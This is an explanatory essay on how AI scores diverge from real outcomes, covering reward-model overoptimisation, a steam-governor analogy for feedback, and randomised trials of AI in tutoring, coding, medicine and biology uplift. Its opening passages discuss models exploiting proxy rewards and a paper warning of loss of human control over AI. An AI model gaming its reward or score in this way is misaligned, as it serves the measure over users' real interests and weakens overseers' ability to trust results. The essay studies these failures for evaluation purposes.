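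*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of language models, compared a proxy reward model with a "gold" score that stood for the true objective. It gives the bias towards long answers as a possible example of causal failure, in which informativeness causes both length and quality. The study warned against extrapolating its curves to more capable systems, where they might not hold, because its own models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The curves are best treated as a historical result, both for that reason and because the gold score was itself a stand-in for what people want.

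*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that precursors of the failures it warns of, including the loss of human control over AI systems, have now appeared in experiments. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The table partly supports the claim about prediction. Nine times in ten, a developer who examined the results of 100 drafts would see no sign of the phrase and would have no reason to expect trouble at 1,000. But a developer who measured quality at each step could find the peak soon after passing it. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the outcome appears and whether the developer can undo the harm, and the paper is mainly concerned with irreversible harm.

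### Matching, as in a steam-engine governor

Searching for the peak step by step is a form of feedback. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at ICML, argues that developers should ask whether proposed improvements in the score still match improvements in the outcome, instead of whether score and outcome are correlated. Its model is the Watt governor, which regulates steam engines.

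Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, explains how the governor works. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close a valve, which lets in less steam. When an additional loom slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. Weinberger points out that the engine's speed settles at a slightly lower value under a heavier load, although textbooks usually state that the governor keeps it constant. The governor maintains a match between the supply of steam and the work the engine has to do.

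The match depends on leaving the speed free to vary. If an engineer held the speed fixed by other means, the arms would stop responding to the load, and so would the steam supply. Similarly, the water level in a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open settles where outflow equals inflow. Widening the drain increases the outflow for a minute or so, until the level falls enough to make the two equal again. A brief experiment on a system with feedback can therefore mislead, because it may detect an effect that disappears in the long run.

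For AI scores, the padding example shows how matching differs from correlation. As before, S = Q + 0.5L and Y = Q − 0.2L. Suppose a developer makes four rounds of changes and gains in quality become harder to find.

| Round | Change in Q | Change in L | Change in S | Change in Y | Total S | Total Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
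| 3 | +0.5 | +2 | +1.5 | +0.1 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 | −0.6 | 6.5 | 2.3 |

Across the original system and the four later versions, total score and total outcome have a correlation of 0.78. A developer who relied on that figure would keep optimising, even though the fourth round made users worse off. The developer needs to track the outcome gained per point of score in each round, which falls from 1 to 0.53 to 0.07 and then to −0.4.

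To check whether the link between score and outcome still holds, the developer has to estimate the effect of each new change on the outcome. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 2, an experiment with 800 users on each version estimates that effect with a standard error of √(4/800 + 4/800) = 0.1. This is precise enough to detect the benefit in the second round and the harm in the fourth, but not to tell whether the third round helped. The developer could test the third and fourth rounds together against the second, which would show a loss of about 0.5. Random audits of released updates could supply some of these measurements.

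The comparison with the governor is weakest here. In the engine, a mismatch between steam and load changes the speed, which moves the valve to correct the mismatch. A mismatch between an AI system's score and its users' welfare changes the training process only if someone measures that welfare and acts on the result. Some companies get this feedback informally. Stanford Data Science summarises a conference talk about a team that keeps expanding its scoring rubrics as customers complain. This brings information about outcomes into the score, but only about problems that customers notice.

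Speed also matters. Weinberger notes that a worker turning the steam valve by hand might react too slowly. If a company updates its AI tutor every month but gets exam results six months after each update, it will release several more updates before learning that the first one did harm. It could update less often, or test pupils' unaided skill every few weeks. The skill test would then be a new score, which the company would have to keep checking against the exam.

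## What have randomised trials found when they measured both a score and an outcome?

Several research teams have checked scores against outcomes. They choose at random who gets an AI system, record how people do while using it, and later measure the same people on something closer to what those people wanted, such as an exam without AI. They can then estimate the effects on the score and the outcome separately by comparing the randomised groups, without assuming that the score is a valid surrogate for the outcome.

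Most of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Few compare a new version of a system with an old one, so the evidence about updates is mostly indirect.

### Why researchers must not adjust for the score

Even when a researcher has both measurements, comparing the outcomes of people who got the same score can mislead. Suppose half the pupils in a trial are strong and half are weak, and an AI tutor helps them solve practice problems but doesn't change what they learn.

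| Pupils | Practice score without the tutor | Practice score with it | Unaided exam in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak half | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Strong half | 70 | 90 | 70 |

Both groups average 60 on the exam, so the tutor has no effect on it. But among pupils with a practice score of 70, those with the tutor are weak and those without it are strong, so comparing them makes it look as though the tutor lowers exam marks by 20. Random assignment had made the two groups equally able, but matching pupils on a score that the tutor raised made the compared groups unequal. Adjusting for a mark from before the trial avoids this problem and usually makes the estimate more precise.

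The group people are assigned to can also affect how long they spend with the AI, how many messages they exchange with it and whether they finish the course. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone by assigned group, whatever they did afterwards, which is called an **intention-to-treat** analysis.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested two mathematics tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave hints and had instructions designed to protect learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Students practised with one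 of the tutors or without AI, and then all took an exam without AI.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior engineers learn Trio, a programming library new to all of them, according to InfoQ (2026). The engineers completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts.

The next table adds two trials that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews. The figures for the Turkish school come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper on that trial.

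| Trial | People | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in all groups | 48% better on practice problems | 17% worse on the exam |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | As above | 127% better on practice problems | Most of that loss avoided |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Two minutes faster, not statistically significant | 50% on the quiz, against 67% in the group without AI |
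| Fan and colleagues | 117 | Better essays | No detectable difference in knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 | Better immediate performance | Worse by about 0.42 standard deviations |

A school that used practice scores to choose between the two tutors would have picked the better one. But it would also have chosen GPT Base over no AI, and its students would then have done worse on the exam. GPT Tutor mostly avoided this loss, which is a much smaller benefit than its 127% gain in practice scores suggests. The experiment compared the two tutors directly, so it is also good evidence that a tutor's design affects how much students learn.

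The estimated loss in the programmers' quiz scores is less certain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports the 17-point gap as 0.74 standard deviations. If each group had 26 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 30 points, so the true loss could be slight or very large.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) notes that the engineers who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug their code scored far lower. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start. Telling everyone to ask for explanations might therefore help less than the comparison suggests.

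Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomising something that changes how people use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when it was cheap. Between the first phase and the last, their average reward rose by 1.32 with cheap help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.95 with no AI. We would expect this order if help replaces practice. However, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no AI about one time in five.

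### Trials in which unaided performance rose

AI access can also improve what people later do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some of their 211 participants AI for a study session and then tested everyone without it. Studying without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and AI access added roughly another quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later.

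Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, so some of their gain on it may not be learning. The gain on the test a week later is better evidence of learning if fewer students broke the rules that time. Again, the students who asked the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

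Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI improved the quality of their drafts. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but their scores were more often either poor or good. Measuring only the average would have missed that AI seemed to have held some junior lawyers back and helped others.

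A study of a call centre suggests the same conclusion. An AI assistant raised productivity, and during outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the workers had also gained experience in the meantime, and a faster chat isn't necessarily better for the customer.

### Doctors who leave out the AI's best advice

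In medicine, an AI system can score well alone but add much less when a person uses it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 cases, based on real ones in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions as appropriate, harmful or in between. A treatment plan scores well if it includes the appropriate actions and avoids the harmful ones. A severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one.

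The tested language models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

A later version of the paper adds a randomised study from April 2026. Each of 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for six cases:

- two with conventional resources and no AI;
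- two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4;
- two with any resource they liked, including AI.

The researchers could therefore compare each doctor's plans with and without AI. Plans scored higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI, and both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the doctors with AI scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of the AI's good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added everything the AI suggested, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI.

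The gap was larger when the researchers regrouped the plans by whether the doctor had actually used AI. They call this comparison non-causal because doctors may use AI more on some cases than on others, and those who use it may differ in skill from those who don't.

The study measured the quality of written plans, not patients' health. Its list of possible actions came from eight language models, so a doctor would probably get no credit for a good idea that none of the models had produced. This may favour plans written with AI's help. Wu and colleagues checked the automatic grading against doctors' judgements and found close agreement, but that check doesn't cover ideas missing from the list.

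An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had a similar pattern. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, and those with a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

### Patients and health workers

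The gap between model and user can be even wider for people without medical training. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used chatbots to decide what was wrong in a medical case and what to do about it.

| Who describes the case | Who decides | Correct condition identified |
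|---|---|---|
| A doctor, in one complete message | The model | 95% |
| A member of the public, in one message | The model | 83% |
| A member of the public, in a conversation | The model | 64% |
| A member of the public, in a conversation | The same person | 34% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Those with a chatbot chose the right course of action, such as going to hospital, 44% of the time, while the model alone was right 56% of the time.

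A benchmark made from real conversations could have revealed the fall from 95% to 64%. Researchers had to observe what people concluded from the model's answers to find the remaining 30 points. Raman and colleagues present this split as an illustration, because the share due to each change depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring patients' health. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2026) describes the design. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a note about each patient, received comments from an AI system and wrote a second note. A fully trained doctor also saw the patient and reviewed both notes without knowing which was which. The main analysis compares the two notes for the same patient, so it is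 not a randomised trial of access to AI. Workers might have improved some notes just by thinking again.

Academic reviewers preferred the plans written with AI, and a company that relied on them would have counted the assistant as a success. But the doctors at the clinics saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. With AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative, and they did not detect significantly more cases of disease. Abaluck and colleagues also found that the workers were only slightly more likely to follow AI advice when it agreed with the doctor than when it didn't.

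### Biology tests and laboratory work

Developers also use scores to estimate the risk of harmful outcomes. For example, governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people produce dangerous viruses, and they often judge this risk by how well models do on written biology tests.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

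Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps as much in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading language models as well as the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

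| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate that forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the rate or cut it by about three quarters. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

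Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

For cell culture, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.059 among everyone in the trial, and was larger, with a p-value of 0.025, among those who attended nearly every session. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so the result for everyone is less likely to be biased.

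Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The contrast with the written tests is suggestive, but the two studies had different participants. The researchers also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of what newer models could do, and an inconclusive trial is weak evidence of safety.

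### Well-being and the amount of use

Researchers have begun to run similar trials on well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a longitudinal randomised study. Such a trial can produce both randomised comparisons and correlations with how much people chose to use the chatbot, and readers can easily confuse the two.

Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Half the participants start with a loneliness score of 60 and use the chatbot for 40 minutes a day, while the other half start at 40 and use it for 10 minutes. If the researchers randomly assign people to a voice or text version, both groups average 50, so the estimated effect of voice is correctly zero. But in each group, heavy users are still 20 points lonelier than light users, and a newspaper could report that a randomised trial had linked the chatbot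 to loneliness.

To learn how the amount of use affects people, researchers have to change it at random, for instance by giving some people a daily limit. The limit is then an instrument for time spent, but it may also affect people's mood directly if they find it annoying. The Facebook deactivation experiment avoided this problem by comparing everyone by assigned group, but an AI companion that replies may affect people differently from a social network.

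### Code written and software used

Many studies measure how much programmers produce with AI. Yao cites an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task 55.8% faster, and three field experiments at large firms in which an assistant raised the number of completed tasks. These are real effects on output, but software users benefit only if the extra output reaches them and does something they need.

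Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found in a field study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The study was not a trial that gave one group an assistant and then tested the same people on a later outcome. If activity rises by 180% and releases by 30%, releases per unit of activity fall by more than half (1.3 / 2.8 = 0.46). Some of the extra activity may improve existing software in ways that don't show up in releases or downloads, and downloads may take time to rise.

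Raman and colleagues argue that evaluation is easier in coding than in healthcare, because developers can test code in conditions much like those in which people will use it. Their argument may hold for checking whether the code works, but such tests don't show whether anyone needed it.

### Why these cases are not a random sample

These studies do not give a reliable estimate of how often scores mislead, because researchers are more likely to run a trial where they suspect a problem, and surprising results attract attention. Suppose that score and outcome rise together for 80 of 100 AI products and fail to do so for the other 20. If researchers publish studies of 16 of the failures but only 8 of the successes, failures will make up two thirds of the published cases but only a fifth of all the products.

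The 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected aren't a random sample either, but they can help researchers decide what a trial should measure. Mondal and Bhardwaj sort them by what went wrong:

- **Proxy displacement** means that the score measures something other than what people need. In one case, nearly 40% of an AI system's code solutions contained security weaknesses, which the usual coding score didn't count.
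- **Temporal collapse** means that evaluators mistake short-run or assisted performance for lasting ability.
- **Distributional concealment** means that a good average hides harm to some groups.

A healthcare algorithm enrolled too few Black patients because it predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs.

### What a trial can get wrong

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines, drawing on standards from medicine, economics and other fields. Several address problems that are unusual in drug trials.

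People in the control group can often open a chatbot on their own phones. If everyone in the AI group uses AI and a fifth of the control group does too, the measured difference is four fifths of the true effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and 4 of the 76 people in that group reported occasionally using AI to study.

The treatment can also change during the trial. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, but Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5, to keep the trial close to the best AI available. Their result is therefore an average over several models.

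The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for a new causal claim, instead of the usual 0.05. Shen and Tamkin's quiz result, with 26 people in each group, has a p-value of about 0.01, so it would not meet the stricter threshold. A stricter threshold prevents some false alarms but makes small trials more likely to miss real harm. The guidelines also stress effect sizes and confidence intervals, which are more informative than either threshold.

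Most trials end too soon to detect a gradual loss of skill. Yao cites a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such a growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4%. Because the study compared results before and after the introduction, other changes over that time may have contributed to the fall.

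Yao's own study covers a longer period but has the same weakness. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ratings rose more slowly for users whose practice looked more AI-assisted. This relation was not clear among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, but skilled programmers could show the same patterns without using AI.

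### Staged evaluation

Drug companies don't begin with a trial of thousands of patients. They test a drug in phases, starting with small studies, and stop if an early phase goes badly. Raman and colleagues propose a similar process for AI in healthcare:

1. Test the system on a benchmark and list the ways in which real use will differ.
2. Collect a small sample of real users' conversations.
3. Measure how far performance falls on them, and improve the system until the fall is acceptable.
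4. Decide which assumptions about people's behaviour matter most and lack evidence.
5. Test those assumptions with behavioural experiments or randomised trials.

To make the first step easier, they suggest that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard", a form on which its designers state who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, and whether the model or a person makes the final decision. With the medical chatbot, the second and third steps would have revealed the fall from 95% to 64% before anyone paid for a trial. If people then nearly always followed the model's advice, researchers would have little left to learn from a trial.

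Mondal and Bhardwaj propose first listing the people a system affects and what each of them wants, and only then choosing measures. For example, a company introducing a coding assistant would consider junior engineers, who need to learn, separately from senior engineers, who mostly need to finish work. It would follow both groups over time and test what they can do without the assistant.

Neither process has a record of successful use yet. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated BenchmarkCards, and Mondal and Bhardwaj's scenario is hypothetical. Evaluating in stages can also discard good systems. A tutor that gives hints would do badly on a benchmark that marks final answers, so a company that tested only its top scorers on pupils might never discover that the hints protect learning. It could reduce this risk by including a few randomly chosen low scorers in the trial.
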